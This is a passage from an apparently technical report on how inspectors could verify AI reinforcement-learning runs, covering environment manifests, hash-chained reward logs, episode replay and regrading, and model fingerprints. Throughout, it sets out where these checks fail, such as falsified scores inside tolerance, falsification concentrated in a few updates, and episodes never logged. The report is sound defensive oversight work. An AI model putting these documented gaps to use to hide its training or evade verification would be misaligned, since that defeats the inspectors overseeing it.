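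Such a history would have been useful to Anthropic, which was still revising its estimates of leaked reasoning four months after the first disclosure. If each episode had carried a version number, an investigator who found the faulty code could have counted the episodes that ran under it. Finding all of the faulty code would still have been hard.

Abdullah's design also keeps rejected proofs and blocked updates visible to an auditor, although the system does not treat them as knowledge. A manifest could similarly keep a record of environments that a developer withdraws, so that a verifier can see what they contained and ask why the developer withdrew them. But Abdullah has tested the prototype only on synthetic data, and the design assumes an operator who may make mistakes but does not cheat. It can expose a rule that changed without notice, but it does not protect against a malicious rule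 author.

Version 1.2 of SLSA adds a separate set of levels for source code. Level 2 covers the code's history and provenance, and level 3 covers the continuous enforcement of technical controls. A developer could apply the same controls to its environments and graders, so that it records changes as programmers make them and doesn't have to reconstruct the history for an audit.

### Websites and outside grading services

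A hash can fix a file that the developer holds, but some environments depend on outside content, such as a live website that the model searches during an episode. If the site's owner changes a page, a verifier who repeats the episode later will see different content.

The developer can save a copy of a website in the environment as an ordinary file, so the model can run without internet access. This works for a fixed set of pages but not for open-ended web search. For open-ended search, the software can record every page the model receives and add each page's hash to the episode record. The verifier can use the recorded pages to repeat the episode, but must trust the developer that the websites sent them. The traffic-hashing devices that Cankaya and colleagues propose for data centers could provide a second record.

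Grading through an outside service is a more serious problem, because the model whose weights are missing determines the reward directly. Suppose a developer sends each answer to another company's language model and uses the score it returns. The developer can commit to the instructions it sends and the name of the model it requests, but it has no weights to hash. Balan and colleagues note that users of such a service cannot verify which model is answering and may be getting a cheaper one than they paid for. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that is not an adopted standard, lists providers that substitute a weaker model without telling their customers.

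The simplest remedy is to grade with a model whose weights the developer can store and hash. A developer that has to use an outside service can at least record every request and response for a verifier to read. Sharif proposes that services sign each output together with information about the model that produced it. The signature would prevent a developer from making up a score and attributing it to the service, but the verifier would still have to trust the service to identify its model honestly.

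Balan and colleagues describe a stronger option, in which the service publicly commits to its model and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that each output came from that model. This requires the service's cooperation and a lot of extra computation.

Until then, a manifest should list which environments depend on outside services. If 100 of the 2,000 environments in the illustrative run did, they would produce about 512,000 episodes at the average rate. A verifier might be unable to regrade any of these if the service had since retired the model.

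### Provenance frameworks for software and AI

Developers could build some of this with the tools software companies already use to trace where their code comes from. Several groups have extended these tools to machine learning. *Sentry* (2025), for example, describes Model Transparency, a Google initiative that proposes using Sigstore and SLSA for machine learning. Spoczynski and colleagues review many of these tools and combine several of them in their own framework, Atlas. The table includes Atlas and AICert, the system that Aguirre and Millet present.

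| Framework | What it records | Whom or what the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment trackers, such as Weights and Biases | Settings, results and files from a training run | The developer, since the records usually carry no authentication |
| AI bill of materials | The model's software components and other metadata | Whoever wrote the list |
| SLSA | How a build platform turned source code into a package | The build platform |
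| in-toto | Who carried out each step of production, and in what order | The people or systems that sign for the steps |
| Sigstore | Signatures and the identities behind them | The identity provider and the log's operator |
| Model signing | A hash of every file in a model | The signer |
| C2PA | The origin and editing history of images and other files | The signer and the editing software |
| Atlas | The inputs and outputs of each pipeline stage, and the steps between | Secure hardware and the log's operator |
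| AICert | The code, data and resulting weights of a fine-tune | A security chip in the server |

Some of these tools are ready to use. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a library that signs and verifies models of any size or format, which a developer could use to sign the weights of a grading model. According to SLSA, its users compare a package's actual provenance with its expected provenance. A manifest would give a verifier something to compare against.

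Signatures help less when the verifier distrusts the signer. CoSAI describes three kinds of claim about a model: that it has a certain hash, that a certain process produced it, or that it has some property, such as a test score. In each case the user first decides whether to trust the signer, and trusts that signer less in future if the claim turns out to be false. That may be enough for a company choosing among suppliers, but an inspector investigating a possible violation needs evidence that doesn't rest on the developer's reputation.

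Atlas and AICert reduce this dependence by using hardware to attest to part of the record. Atlas hashes the inputs and outputs of each pipeline stage, and each output's record includes hashes of its inputs' records. A verifier can follow these hashes from a finished model back to its data. Atlas slowed training by less than 8 percent in preliminary tests that fine-tuned small models. Spoczynski and colleagues report that support for attestation is limited on accelerators, which do most of the computation in training a large model.

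AICert is a proof of concept with a narrower scope. It covers fine-tuning, uses publicly available data and runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. When Aguirre and Millet published it, no third party had audited it and nobody had tested its robustness.

Balan and colleagues found no working system that verified an AI pipeline from end to end. Researchers had built proofs for separate stages, but a verifier also has to know that each stage's output is the next stage's input. For reinforcement learning, the manifest's root could provide one of those links. A 32-byte entry in the training record would then represent all 2,000 environments and their graders, and a verifier could trace any of them from the finished model's record.

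### Committed code and the code that ran

A hash in a training record doesn't show that the cluster executed the hashed file. In the ledger from *Auditability Is Not One Property*, an intact hash chain certifies that nobody edited the record afterwards, but the paper says its audit does not certify the original training process or the configuration of the training software.

Systems that check training therefore use the commitment as a starting point. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a protocol in which the verifier has a hash of the function that the trainer says it used to update the weights. The protocol then recomputes a random sample of the recorded updates with that function. Without the recomputation, a trainer could declare one function and use another, and the hash would still match the declared one.

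The same applies to environments and graders. A developer could lodge a manifest of 2,000 harmless environments, train the model on something else, and later open every item correctly. The commitment would prove that the files had not changed since the developer lodged the root, but not that the developer had ever run them.

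## Checking the reward log by replaying episodes and grading them again

To find out whether the committed environments and graders ran, the verifier has to repeat some of the work. It picks episodes from the reward log, reruns the committed environment with the model's recorded actions, regrades the result, and tests whether the declared checkpoint wrote the model's side of the transcript. The log must hold enough information to make this possible.

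### What a log entry must contain

A log that lists only the model's tokens and a score is not enough. The verifier needs roughly the following for each episode:

| Field | What the verifier uses it for |
|---|---|
| Manifest version | Finding the environment and grader files that applied at the time |
| Task and random seeds | Setting up the same task and repeating the random choice of tokens |
| Hash of the model checkpoint | Finding the weights that should have written the episode |
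| Full transcript, with tool results | Replaying the model's actions and comparing their effects |
| Exact grader input | Seeing what the grader could read |
| Raw score, with any text the grader wrote | Comparing the logged grade with a second one |
| Final reward | Seeing how other rules changed the score before training |
| Hash of the previous entry | Detecting later edits |

The grader's raw score can differ a lot from the final reward. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes Prime Intellect's predecessor to INTELLECT-3, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to solve math and coding problems while keeping its reasoning to a requested length. The grader gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The software then subtracted 0.0003 for every token by which the response missed the requested length. A correct 5,000-token response to a prompt that requested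 4,000 tokens therefore earned 0.7. If the log gave only the 0.7, a verifier who ran the grader again would get 1 and might suspect fraud.

The checkpoint field also has to identify the weights that generated the episode, which may not be the latest ones. INTELLECT-2 generated episodes with weights at least two updates old, because sending new weights to all the machines took 14 minutes on average. INTELLECT-3 could change weights in the middle of an episode, so its log would have to list which version generated each token.

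Reproducing a model's output to the last bit requires many more settings. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the type and number of chips, the versions of the software libraries, the numerical format, how the software divides the model among chips, and the other requests in the same batch. The developer can record most of these once per run, but the mix of requests changes constantly from batch to batch. The paper calls these records necessary controls but says they don't guarantee an exact match. They help a verifier work out why a replay failed.

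### Chaining the entries together

Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, as with new versions of a manifest, so an altered entry no longer matches the hashes that follow. *Auditability Is Not One Property* reports a small test in which the author copied a log of 100,000 decisions and changed the reward in the first record without updating the hashes. The checking program rejected the copy at step 1.

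That test catches only careless edits, because someone who controls the whole log could also recompute every later hash. The developer therefore has to deposit the latest hash with a third party at regular intervals, as it does with the manifest. If the developer of the illustrative run deposits a hash every day, an undetected edit can reach back at most one day, or about 512,000 episodes. Depositing one after every update, roughly every three minutes, reduces that to 1,024 episodes.

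Chaining episodes one by one would be awkward in a large run, since thousands finish on different machines at about the same time. The developer can instead put the 1,024 episodes of each update into a Merkle tree and chain the roots of the 10,000 trees. Showing that an episode belongs to its update then takes ten neighboring hashes, or 320 bytes.

The chain can't show that any entry was true when the software wrote it. If a grader returns 0.2 and the logging code writes 0.9, the chain preserves the 0.9.

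### Running the environment again

In the first check, the verifier starts the environment from the recorded seed, feeds in the recorded actions one at a time, and compares what happens with the log. This doesn't require running the model, so it mostly needs ordinary processors.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* reports a replay test on two standard exercises: CartPole-v1, in which the program balances a pole on a moving cart, and Acrobot-v1, in which it swings up a two-jointed arm. The author trained small networks on each exercise from eight random seeds. For each recorded step, the checking program ran the environment again and compared the new state, the reward and the two markers that show whether the episode had ended with the recorded values. A check passed only if the 32-bit numbers were exactly equal. All 1,122,403 checks on CartPole and all 1,742,570 on Acrobot passed.

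An early version of the program tested only whether a replay reproduced some overall statistics. The author replaced that version because matching statistics don't show that each step matches.

The result holds for one configuration of hardware and software, and the author did not test replay on different hardware. The exercises are also very simple. The state of CartPole is four numbers, and a short formula computes the next four. A software engineering environment has a file system, running programs and a clock, and any of them can make an honest replay differ from the original, for example when a command prints the time.

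*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which replays the work of language-model agents to find the causes of their failures, suggests a way to handle this. The software records every input that could vary, including the model's own output, and reruns the predictable parts using those recordings. The paper also reports the share of actions that match on replay rather than assuming that replay is exact.

To check tool results, a verifier can rerun commands whose results depend only on files in the container and take the contents of a live web page from the log. But the replay can't confirm anything taken from the log. The manifest should therefore list in advance which results may vary, so that a developer can't add an exception after a replay fails.

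If the replay matches, the committed environment responds to those actions as the log describes, but the actions might still have come from another model or a person.

### Grading the episode again

The verifier next runs the committed grader on the recorded grader input and compares the new score with the logged one. The verifier should also rebuild the grader input from the transcript, following the declaration's rules about what the grader may read, and compare it with the recorded input. This comparison would have exposed the leaks of private reasoning to graders at Anthropic and OpenAI. Regrading alone would have missed them because the recorded input already included the leaked reasoning.

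If the grader is a fixed program, grading an episode again should give exactly the same score. INTELLECT-2 used such programs to compare mathematical answers with a reference and to run tests on code. Code that passed only some of its tests got 0, partly to discourage the model from memorizing the public tests. Because there are only two possible scores, any mismatch is easy to see. It may still have an innocent cause, such as a test with a time limit that passes on a fast machine and fails on a slow one. The verifier can run such a test several times to see whether the result is stable.

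For software tasks, the tests run on the files the model left behind, so the verifier has to rebuild those files by replaying the model's actions in the environment before grading the episode again.

INTELLECT-2 did not grade episodes again. Volunteers' machines generated the episodes, and the project's published checks on rewards test only whether each value lies within permitted bounds, so a false score inside those bounds would pass. Grading a sample again would have been fairly easy, since the graders were fixed programs.

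A language-model grader is harder to check because its score can change on a second run. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input gave the same tokens. A different token in a grader's output can change the score, but doesn't have to.

The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. To set one, it grades a set of episodes many times with the committed grader on trusted machines and measures how much the scores vary. It then picks a threshold that honestly produced scores seldom cross.

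Suppose a grader gives scores between 0 and 1, and repeated scores for the same episode follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The logged score and the new score both vary, so their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the verifier is willing to flag 1 percent of honest scores by mistake, it has to allow differences of up to 0.18. If someone raised a logged score by 0.1, the check would then flag that episode only about 12 percent of the time. Regrading the episode 50 times and averaging the new scores raises this to about 28 percent, but more grading hardly helps after that because the random error in the logged score remains.

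A change of 0.1 in reward can matter. When all attempts at a task would otherwise score the same, that change is the only difference the model learns from, as in the earlier example of a grader that took 0.1 off for candid reasoning.

Averaging over many episodes helps detect changes if they are common. If every score from one environment were 0.1 too high, the average difference over 100 episodes would be 14 times its standard error, which is easy to detect. If the same change affected 1 percent of all episodes, the average difference over 3,200 of them would move by only 0.001, less than its standard error. Even when the developer is honest, a tolerance with a 1 percent false-alarm rate flags about 32 episodes in a sample of 3,200, and the verifier has to look into each one.

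If the developer logs the text a model grader wrote and the random seed it used, the verifier can test whether the committed grading model produced that text, using the same methods that check the trained model's own episodes. This works better than comparing two noisy scores, because the score follows from the text. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a reward model's score was correct without revealing the model, but it takes far more computation.

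### Checking which model wrote the episode

The third check tests whether the declared model wrote the episode. An episode written by another model can still come from the right environment and have the right score, but training on it would teach the declared model to imitate the other one, and the declaration would not show this.

In the methods below, the verifier gives the declared checkpoint the finished transcript to process all at once. At each position, the model computes what it would have written next given the transcript so far, so a mismatch at one token does not carry over to the rest. If the checkpoint wrote the episode again instead, small rounding differences could make the new text diverge from the original. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that models often process finished text three to five times as fast as they write it.

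#### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally to produce each token. At every 32nd token, the machine generating the episode takes the activations of the model's last layer, which number 4,096 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It packs the 128 largest and their positions into 258 bytes. Storing the full activations for all 32 tokens in each interval would take 262 kilobytes.

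Rounding distorts large activations less than small ones. Computers store each activation as a set of digits and an exponent that gives its scale. Ong and colleagues generated responses to 2,000 prompts, recomputed the activations at the 2,048th token and compared the 128 largest in each response with the originals. About 99.5 percent had the same exponent.

The verifier recomputes the activations and rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much. In tests with different chips and software, honest fingerprints had at most 28 mismatched exponents. When Ong and colleagues secretly added instructions to the prompt, at least 67 differed, and when they used another model, at least 125 did. They report no false alarms and no misses in the settings they tested. This evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because they chose the thresholds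 after analyzing errors from some of the same experiments.

INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC in a real training run. People around the world lent machines to generate episodes, and Prime Intellect had no reason to trust them. Every episode came with fingerprints, and validators run by the project checked a random selection. Making the fingerprints slowed text generation by about 1 percent, and the checks typically finished within a minute. If a file of episodes failed, the project discarded it and expelled the machine that sent it.

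The project also prevented contributors from choosing easy tasks. A formula assigned tasks to each machine based on its address, the training step and the number of files it had already submitted, and the validators repeated the calculation. An inspector could ask for a similar method, so that a developer cannot pick tasks by hand and claim they were selected at random.

Prime Intellect ran both the trainer and the validators, and used the validators to check outsiders. An inspector has to check the developer and can't trust validators that the developer runs, so somebody other than the developer must choose the episodes and run the comparison. The fingerprints should still add little overhead.

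One weakness of TOPLOC for checking training records is that it struggles with small differences between models. Ong and colleagues say that slight updates to a model's weights are significantly harder to detect than a change of model, and successive checkpoints in reinforcement learning differ by just such an update. TOPLOC can probably show that an episode came from the declared model or something close to it, but it may not distinguish the checkpoint after update 5,000 from the one after update 5,001, or from a lightly fine-tuned copy. Findings conflict even on quantization, a larger change in which the operator rounds the model's weights to save memory. Jaghouar and colleagues write that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized models, but Karvonen and colleagues found that its fixed threshold was not sensitive enough to do so.

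The other weakness is that a matching fingerprint shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that it wrote it, and a dishonest operator could exploit this difference. INTELLECT-2 added rough checks on how the tokens were probably generated. For instance, if an episode stopped early, the model had to have given stopping a probability above 0.1 at that point.

#### Repeating the random choices

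Karvonen and colleagues close much of this gap with a method called Token-DiFR, which relies on the fact that a model's choice of tokens isn't really random once the seed is known.

At each position the model gives every possible token a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. Common text-generation software adds some noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

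z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i,

where ℓ_i is the logit of token *i*, T is the temperature (a setting for how random the choice is), and g_i is noise that the software computes from the seed. A verifier with the same seed gets the same noise, so it knows which token the declared model should have picked. The score for each position is the gap

δ = z(verifier's token) − z(logged token).

The gap is zero if the logged token is the one with the verifier's highest total. Suppose the verifier computes totals of 5.10 for "Queens" and 5.08 for "New", and the log has "New". The gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If the logged token's total were −2.5, the gap would be 7.6, and rounding would be a very poor explanation.

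In honest runs, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The developer therefore has little freedom to substitute text from elsewhere, because nearly every token has to agree with the seed. The developer also needs no extra computation, as long as it logs the seed and the verifier knows the procedure for choosing tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. They averaged the gaps over batches of tokens and scored how well the average separated honest from incorrect configurations while keeping false alarms at or below 1 percent, with 1 meaning perfect separation. With 300 tokens, the method scored above 0.999 at detecting model weights rounded to 4 bits. Subtler changes, such as rounding only the numbers that the model stores about earlier text, typically took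 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The choice of honest runs used to set the threshold affected which changes the method could detect. For the 30-billion-parameter model, one standard software package produced gaps about as large as those from the subtle rounding change. If the verifier counts runs with that package as honest, it has to accept the rounding change too. Karvonen and colleagues left the package out of their main analysis, but variation between two types of chip still hid a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the developer, the method detected this change too, with a few thousand tokens.

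An inspector can make the test much more precise by requiring the replay to run on equipment that matches the original. Long reasoning episodes also help, because a single one may contain enough tokens to judge on its own. If episodes are short, the inspector has to pool many of them and can only judge the batch as a whole.

The same paper describes a second fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which compresses activations with a random projection known to both sides. It detected 4-bit rounding with only two tokens. In the hardest comparison, where text was generated on one type of chip and checked on another, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach a score of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32. Like TOPLOC, it cannot show how the text was produced, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining it with Token-DiFR when high confidence is needed.

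The tests did not cover two checkpoints one update apart. They also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts text for a larger one. A developer that uses it would need to modify the check and possibly add entries to its log.

### Software that gives the same answer every time

None of these tolerances would be needed if the computation gave identical results each time. In 2025, Thinking Machines published batch-independent routines that achieve this for text generation but run somewhat more slowly, and other groups have since tried different designs.

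*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that fixes the software, the seeds and the order of operations. Two separate machines with H100 chips ran 1,000 prompts, and the system hashed the prompt, logits and tokens together for each response. Every hash matched across 10,000 runs. Logits from H100 chips and the older A100 chips differed by about one part in ten million, which is enough to change a hash completely. A verifier would therefore need the same type of chip as the developer.

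*LLM-42* (2026) generates text with the usual fast routines and corrects it afterwards. At regular intervals, the system processes a window of recent tokens again. If the second pass produces different tokens, the system goes back and replaces the original ones. This works because the two passes usually produce the same next token when the earlier text is the same.

The hash of the logits is the most valuable part of EigenAI's approach for an inspector. Two neighboring checkpoints might produce the same short answer, but their logits would almost certainly differ slightly. If the developer logged these hashes during training and the verifier could reproduce them, the verifier could distinguish update 5,000 from update 5,001, and either one from a lightly fine-tuned copy. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large reinforcement-learning run. It would be especially difficult in systems like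 INTELLECT-3, where the weights change during an episode, because the verifier would have to switch weights at exactly the same points.

### The three checks on the illustrative run

Suppose the verifier draws 3,200 of the 10.24 million episodes at random and applies all three checks. That is one episode in 3,200.

The check takes little computation. INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much computation to generate episodes as to train on them. If the illustrative run divided its 1.92 million chip-hours the same way, generation took about 1.57 million chip-hours, and generating the sampled episodes again would take about 490 chip-hours. Processing them as finished text is three to five times as fast, so it takes roughly 100 to 160 chip-hours, or less than 0.01 percent of the run. Running the environments and test-based graders adds some time on ordinary processors, and model graders add more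 chip-hours.

The fingerprints need little space. If an episode averages 10,000 tokens, TOPLOC's fingerprints for the whole run come to about 0.8 terabytes.

Checkpoints are the bigger burden. To replay a random sample of 3,200 episodes, the verifier needs the weights from about 2,700 different updates. At 62 gigabytes per checkpoint, the size of INTELLECT-2's weights, the verifier would load about 170 terabytes. The developer would have to store every checkpoint, 620 terabytes in total, because it can't know in advance which ones the verifier will need. INTELLECT-2's distribution servers kept only the last five.

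The verifier could load far fewer checkpoints by choosing 100 updates at random and checking 32 episodes from each. If someone falsified 0.1 percent of the episodes and spread them evenly over training, this would work as well as before, with about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. But if they concentrated the same number of falsified episodes in ten whole updates, the verifier would have only about a 10 percent chance of choosing any of those ten. Sampling fewer updates therefore makes concentrated falsification harder to detect, so a careful verifier would sample episodes from many updates, even though this means loading more checkpoints.

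The odds also depend on what kind of difference the verifier is looking for:

| Difference from the declaration | Check that could reveal it | When it might escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered a tool result | Environment replay | The result came from a live outside service |
| Someone altered a score from a test-based grader | Second grading | The tests give unstable results |
| Someone altered a score from a model grader | Second grading | The change is within the tolerance |
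| A different model wrote the episode | Token-DiFR, or fingerprints | The episode is short, or the chips differ |
| A lightly fine-tuned copy wrote the episode | Exact comparison of logits | The software isn't deterministic |
| The episode is not in the log | None of them | Always |

### Episodes missing from the log

Because the verifier draws its sample from the log, all three checks miss an episode that nobody logged. A hash chain breaks if the developer deletes an entry after lodging a later hash, but it can't reveal an entry that the software never wrote. The verifier can catch some of these omissions from the structure of the run. The illustrative run should have 1,024 episodes for every update, and a group with 15 attempts would stand out if the manifest calls for 16. When a seed determines the choice of tasks, the verifier can also work out which tasks should appear and look for gaps.

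These counts only work if the log includes the episodes that the trainer discarded. INTELLECT-2 discarded groups in which every attempt earned the same reward, because the model could not learn from them, and kept generating episodes until it had a full batch. The number of attempts therefore varied from step to step. If a developer logs only the episodes it kept, the verifier cannot tell a legitimate discard from an omission.

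Such counts also can't reveal a separate training run whose software doesn't write to a log. The traffic hashes of Cankaya and colleagues might give the verifier a second record to compare with the log. Otherwise, the verifier has to check whether the logged episodes and rewards are enough to produce the weights.

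## Checking that the logged data and rewards produced the weights

A false reward leads to a different weight update, and a verifier can use this to test the log. Suppose four attempts at one task score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 gives advantages of 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. If someone changes the second score to 1, the mean rises to 0.75 and the advantages become 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 and 0.25. The one altered score changes all four advantages, and the update now makes the second attempt more likely instead of less likely.

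Let g_i be the change in the weights that makes attempt *i* more likely. Leaving aside refinements such as limits on the size of an update, the original scores move the weights in the direction

g_1 − g_2 − g_3 + g_4,

while the altered scores move them in the direction

g_1 + g_2 − 3g_3 + g_4.

A verifier who has the weights from before and after an update can recompute the update from the logged episodes and rewards and check whether it produces the recorded next weights. This recomputation also covers the filtering and averaging.

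Re-execution can't distinguish scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1 from scores of 3, 2, 2 and 3, because both sets give the same advantages. The difference doesn't affect the weights, but the verifier still has to regrade some episodes to check the logged scores. The verifier also has to check which model generated the episodes, because re-execution takes them as given.

Checking the updates takes less computing than the original run, because the verifier can read the episodes from the log instead of generating them again. If the illustrative run divided its work as INTELLECT-2 did, the updates took only about 350,000 of its 1.92 million chip-hours, or 35 per update, and generating episodes took the rest.

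Storage is harder because the verifier also needs the optimizer state to repeat an update. This state holds the running averages of past updates that the trainer uses to compute the next one. A common optimizer keeps two of these averages for every weight. At four bytes each, they add 256 gigabytes to the 62-gigabyte checkpoint of a model with 32 billion weights. Saving the checkpoint and optimizer state after each of the 10,000 updates would take about 3.2 petabytes. Rounding differences can also prevent an honest re-execution from reproducing the recorded weights exactly. Researchers have tried several ways to deal with these two problems.

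### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed using a record of training as evidence that someone had done the training. They wanted to settle disputes over stolen models, where two parties claim to have trained the same model, and to check the work of untrusted machines in distributed training.

The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data items went into each batch, a hash of those items, and the training settings. The verifier selects the pairs of consecutive checkpoints with the largest changes in weights. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training up to the later one, and accepts the result if it is within a set distance of the recorded weights. Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes because genuine updates tend to be small, while a forged record is likely to contain a large jump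 somewhere.

They check short stretches of training because rounding errors accumulate. In one experiment, they trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data order. They measured the error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating one step at a time gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run gave an error of about 0.96, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be.

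Switching on the software's deterministic settings reduced this to about 0.57, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. The settings made no difference for the larger ResNet-50. Saving a checkpoint about once per pass through the data, as many developers do anyway, kept the error well below that of a full repeat.

Several groups, including Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), later produced false proofs that the verifier would accept. Their paper, *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning*, also explains why nobody could prove the method either secure or insecure.

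One reason is the tolerance, which lets some forgeries through if it is too wide and rejects honest trainers if it is too narrow. To prove that a particular setting was good enough, researchers would need a precise mathematical description of how hardware noise affects the weights' path during training, and they don't have one.

The other reason concerns a forger inventing a training history for a finished model. The method is secure only if this takes at least as much work as real training. That depends on whether knowing the final weights makes it easier to find another sequence of training steps that produces them, which is an open problem in learning theory. Fang and colleagues conclude that secure versions will probably need more cryptography, including commitments to the dataset.

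A developer under inspection can address the second problem by depositing hashes of its checkpoints as training proceeds, which prevents it from inventing a history after it has the final weights, but the tolerance problem remains. Jia and colleagues were concerned with forgers who try to use less computing power than the original trainer did. A developer hiding a forbidden reward is a stronger adversary because it might be willing to use twice as much.

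### Proof-of-training-data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) asked what data produced a given set of weights, which is the more important question for an inspector. They call any protocol that answers it a proof-of-training-data. The prover gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings and code, and a series of checkpoints. The verifier promises to keep all of this secret.

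Their first safeguard limits the prover's freedom to choose a convenient starting point or order of data. The prover hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes, adds a 32-bit number of its own choice and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d_1) ‖ H(d_2) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ s_rand).

The value *s* then seeds both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document changes the seed and produces a completely different order. A prover that added or altered a document afterwards would therefore have to explain why the checkpoints fit the old order. The number s_rand lets an honest developer run several experiments on the same dataset.

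The second safeguard is a cheap test that the verifier can apply to every segment of the run. It relies on a tendency of models to memorize what they have just seen. Developers measure how well a model predicts a text by its loss, which is lower for text that the model finds more predictable. Choi and colleagues define the memorization of an item *d* by a model with weights *W* as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d.

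If the held-out texts have an average loss of 3.2 and the item has a loss of 2.9, its memorization is 0.3. On average, this value jumps at the checkpoint just after the model trains on the item, then fades. If the prover claims that a segment of data led to a checkpoint, the verifier can look for this jump, which an invented checkpoint doesn't show.

The test can also give an upper bound on how much of the declared data the prover left out. The verifier finds the memorization gain that 10 percent of held-out texts fall below. If the prover skipped the entire segment, about 10 percent of the segment's items should fall below that value too. If only 5 percent do, the prover skipped at most about half of the segment.

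Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They could distinguish honest segments from segments with even small omissions by testing 1 percent of the data in each segment. They found the same memorization pattern in public checkpoints of Pythia models with up to one billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger models. The pattern weakened near the end of training, when the updates were smaller. The new tests used about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training.

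When a segment looks suspicious, the verifier re-executes it. Re-executing entire runs would be too expensive to do often because, according to Choi and colleagues, a government would have to spend as much on computing as all the AI developers it audits.

The memorization test can find data that the prover falsely claims to have used, but an inspector looking for hidden rewards is concerned about data that the prover used and didn't declare. The verifier can't test for memorization of text it has never seen, but it can check whether the weights moved further than the declared data would explain. This check exposed a segment in which the model had trained on 50 percent more text of the same kind, and another with 5 percent more text of a different kind (computer code). Choi and colleagues say their method would miss modest additions in a few segments and can't yet detect a planted backdoor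 (a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers).

### Finding the disputed step

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a scheme that is "optimistic" in that the client accepts the trainer's result unless someone challenges it. If an auditor repeats the run and gets a different model, the auditor has to show where the training went wrong, so that a judge with little computing power can decide who is right.

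Both sides put hashes of their checkpoints into a Merkle tree and compare the roots. If the roots match, every checkpoint matches. If they differ, the two sides compare the hashes for the first half of the run. If those match, the first disagreement is in the second half. Otherwise, it is in the first half. They keep halving the range until they find a matching checkpoint followed immediately by one that differs.

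This takes at most 14 rounds for the 10,000 updates of the illustrative run. The judge then re-executes a single update, which takes about 35 chip-hours. The procedure also protects honest trainers, because an auditor can't win just by claiming that the results differ. A trainer that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

The search only works if honest training gives exactly the same weights on both sides, even if they use different chips. Srivastava and colleagues achieve this by computing each layer of the model with more digits than they need and then rounding. Rounding usually removes the differences between chips, but occasionally a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that the two sides round it differently. If one chip computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3.

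The trainer therefore records which way it rounded whenever a value falls near a boundary, and the auditor copies that choice if its own result differs. Each entry has three possible values (down, up or ignore), and five entries fit in one byte.

With this log, training on three types of Nvidia chip gave identical weights. The tests covered full training of ResNet-50, with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuning of a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as before for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The auditor needed the log for only about 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so the trainer has to record them all.

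That makes the log very large. For GPT-2, it took up about 20 megabytes per step of only 512 tokens. If the illustrative run's episodes average 10,000 tokens each, it trains on about 100 billion tokens. At the same rate, its rounding log would take up about 4 petabytes, even for a model no bigger than GPT-2. Any frontier-scale run also depends on distributed training, where many chips share the work, and Srivastava and colleagues left that to future research.

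Their auditor has to repeat the whole run before starting the search. That may be reasonable for a small company that suspects its supplier of planting a backdoor. A treaty inspector would need a computing cluster comparable to the developer's, so the search is more useful to an inspector who already has reason to doubt a particular run.

### Accepting small differences

OVIG, the system for checking outsourced training that also commits the task in advance, doesn't need the rounding log because it accepts small differences. Su and colleagues split the run into intervals, and the trainer keeps only the state at the ends of each interval. After the trainer commits to all of this evidence, a random draw selects some intervals, and a committee of verifiers re-executes them.

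The committee compares gradients, the changes that the trainer computes for each weight before it applies limits and scaling. Those later operations can shrink a deviation until it is hard to see in the weights. The committee also looks at how the differences are distributed, for instance their size for the median weight and for the most extreme 1 percent, because a single overall distance could hide a large deviation in a small number of weights.

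Someone first decides how large a difference is too large by running the same training honestly on different chips and measuring how much the gradients vary. Su and colleagues did this on ten GPUs with language, vision and diffusion models. Honest differences shrank as training went on, so a short run at the start was enough to set the boundary. The highest false alarm rate was below 0.5 percent with fixed settings and 1.1 percent when they reused a boundary for different data, chips or parts of the model.

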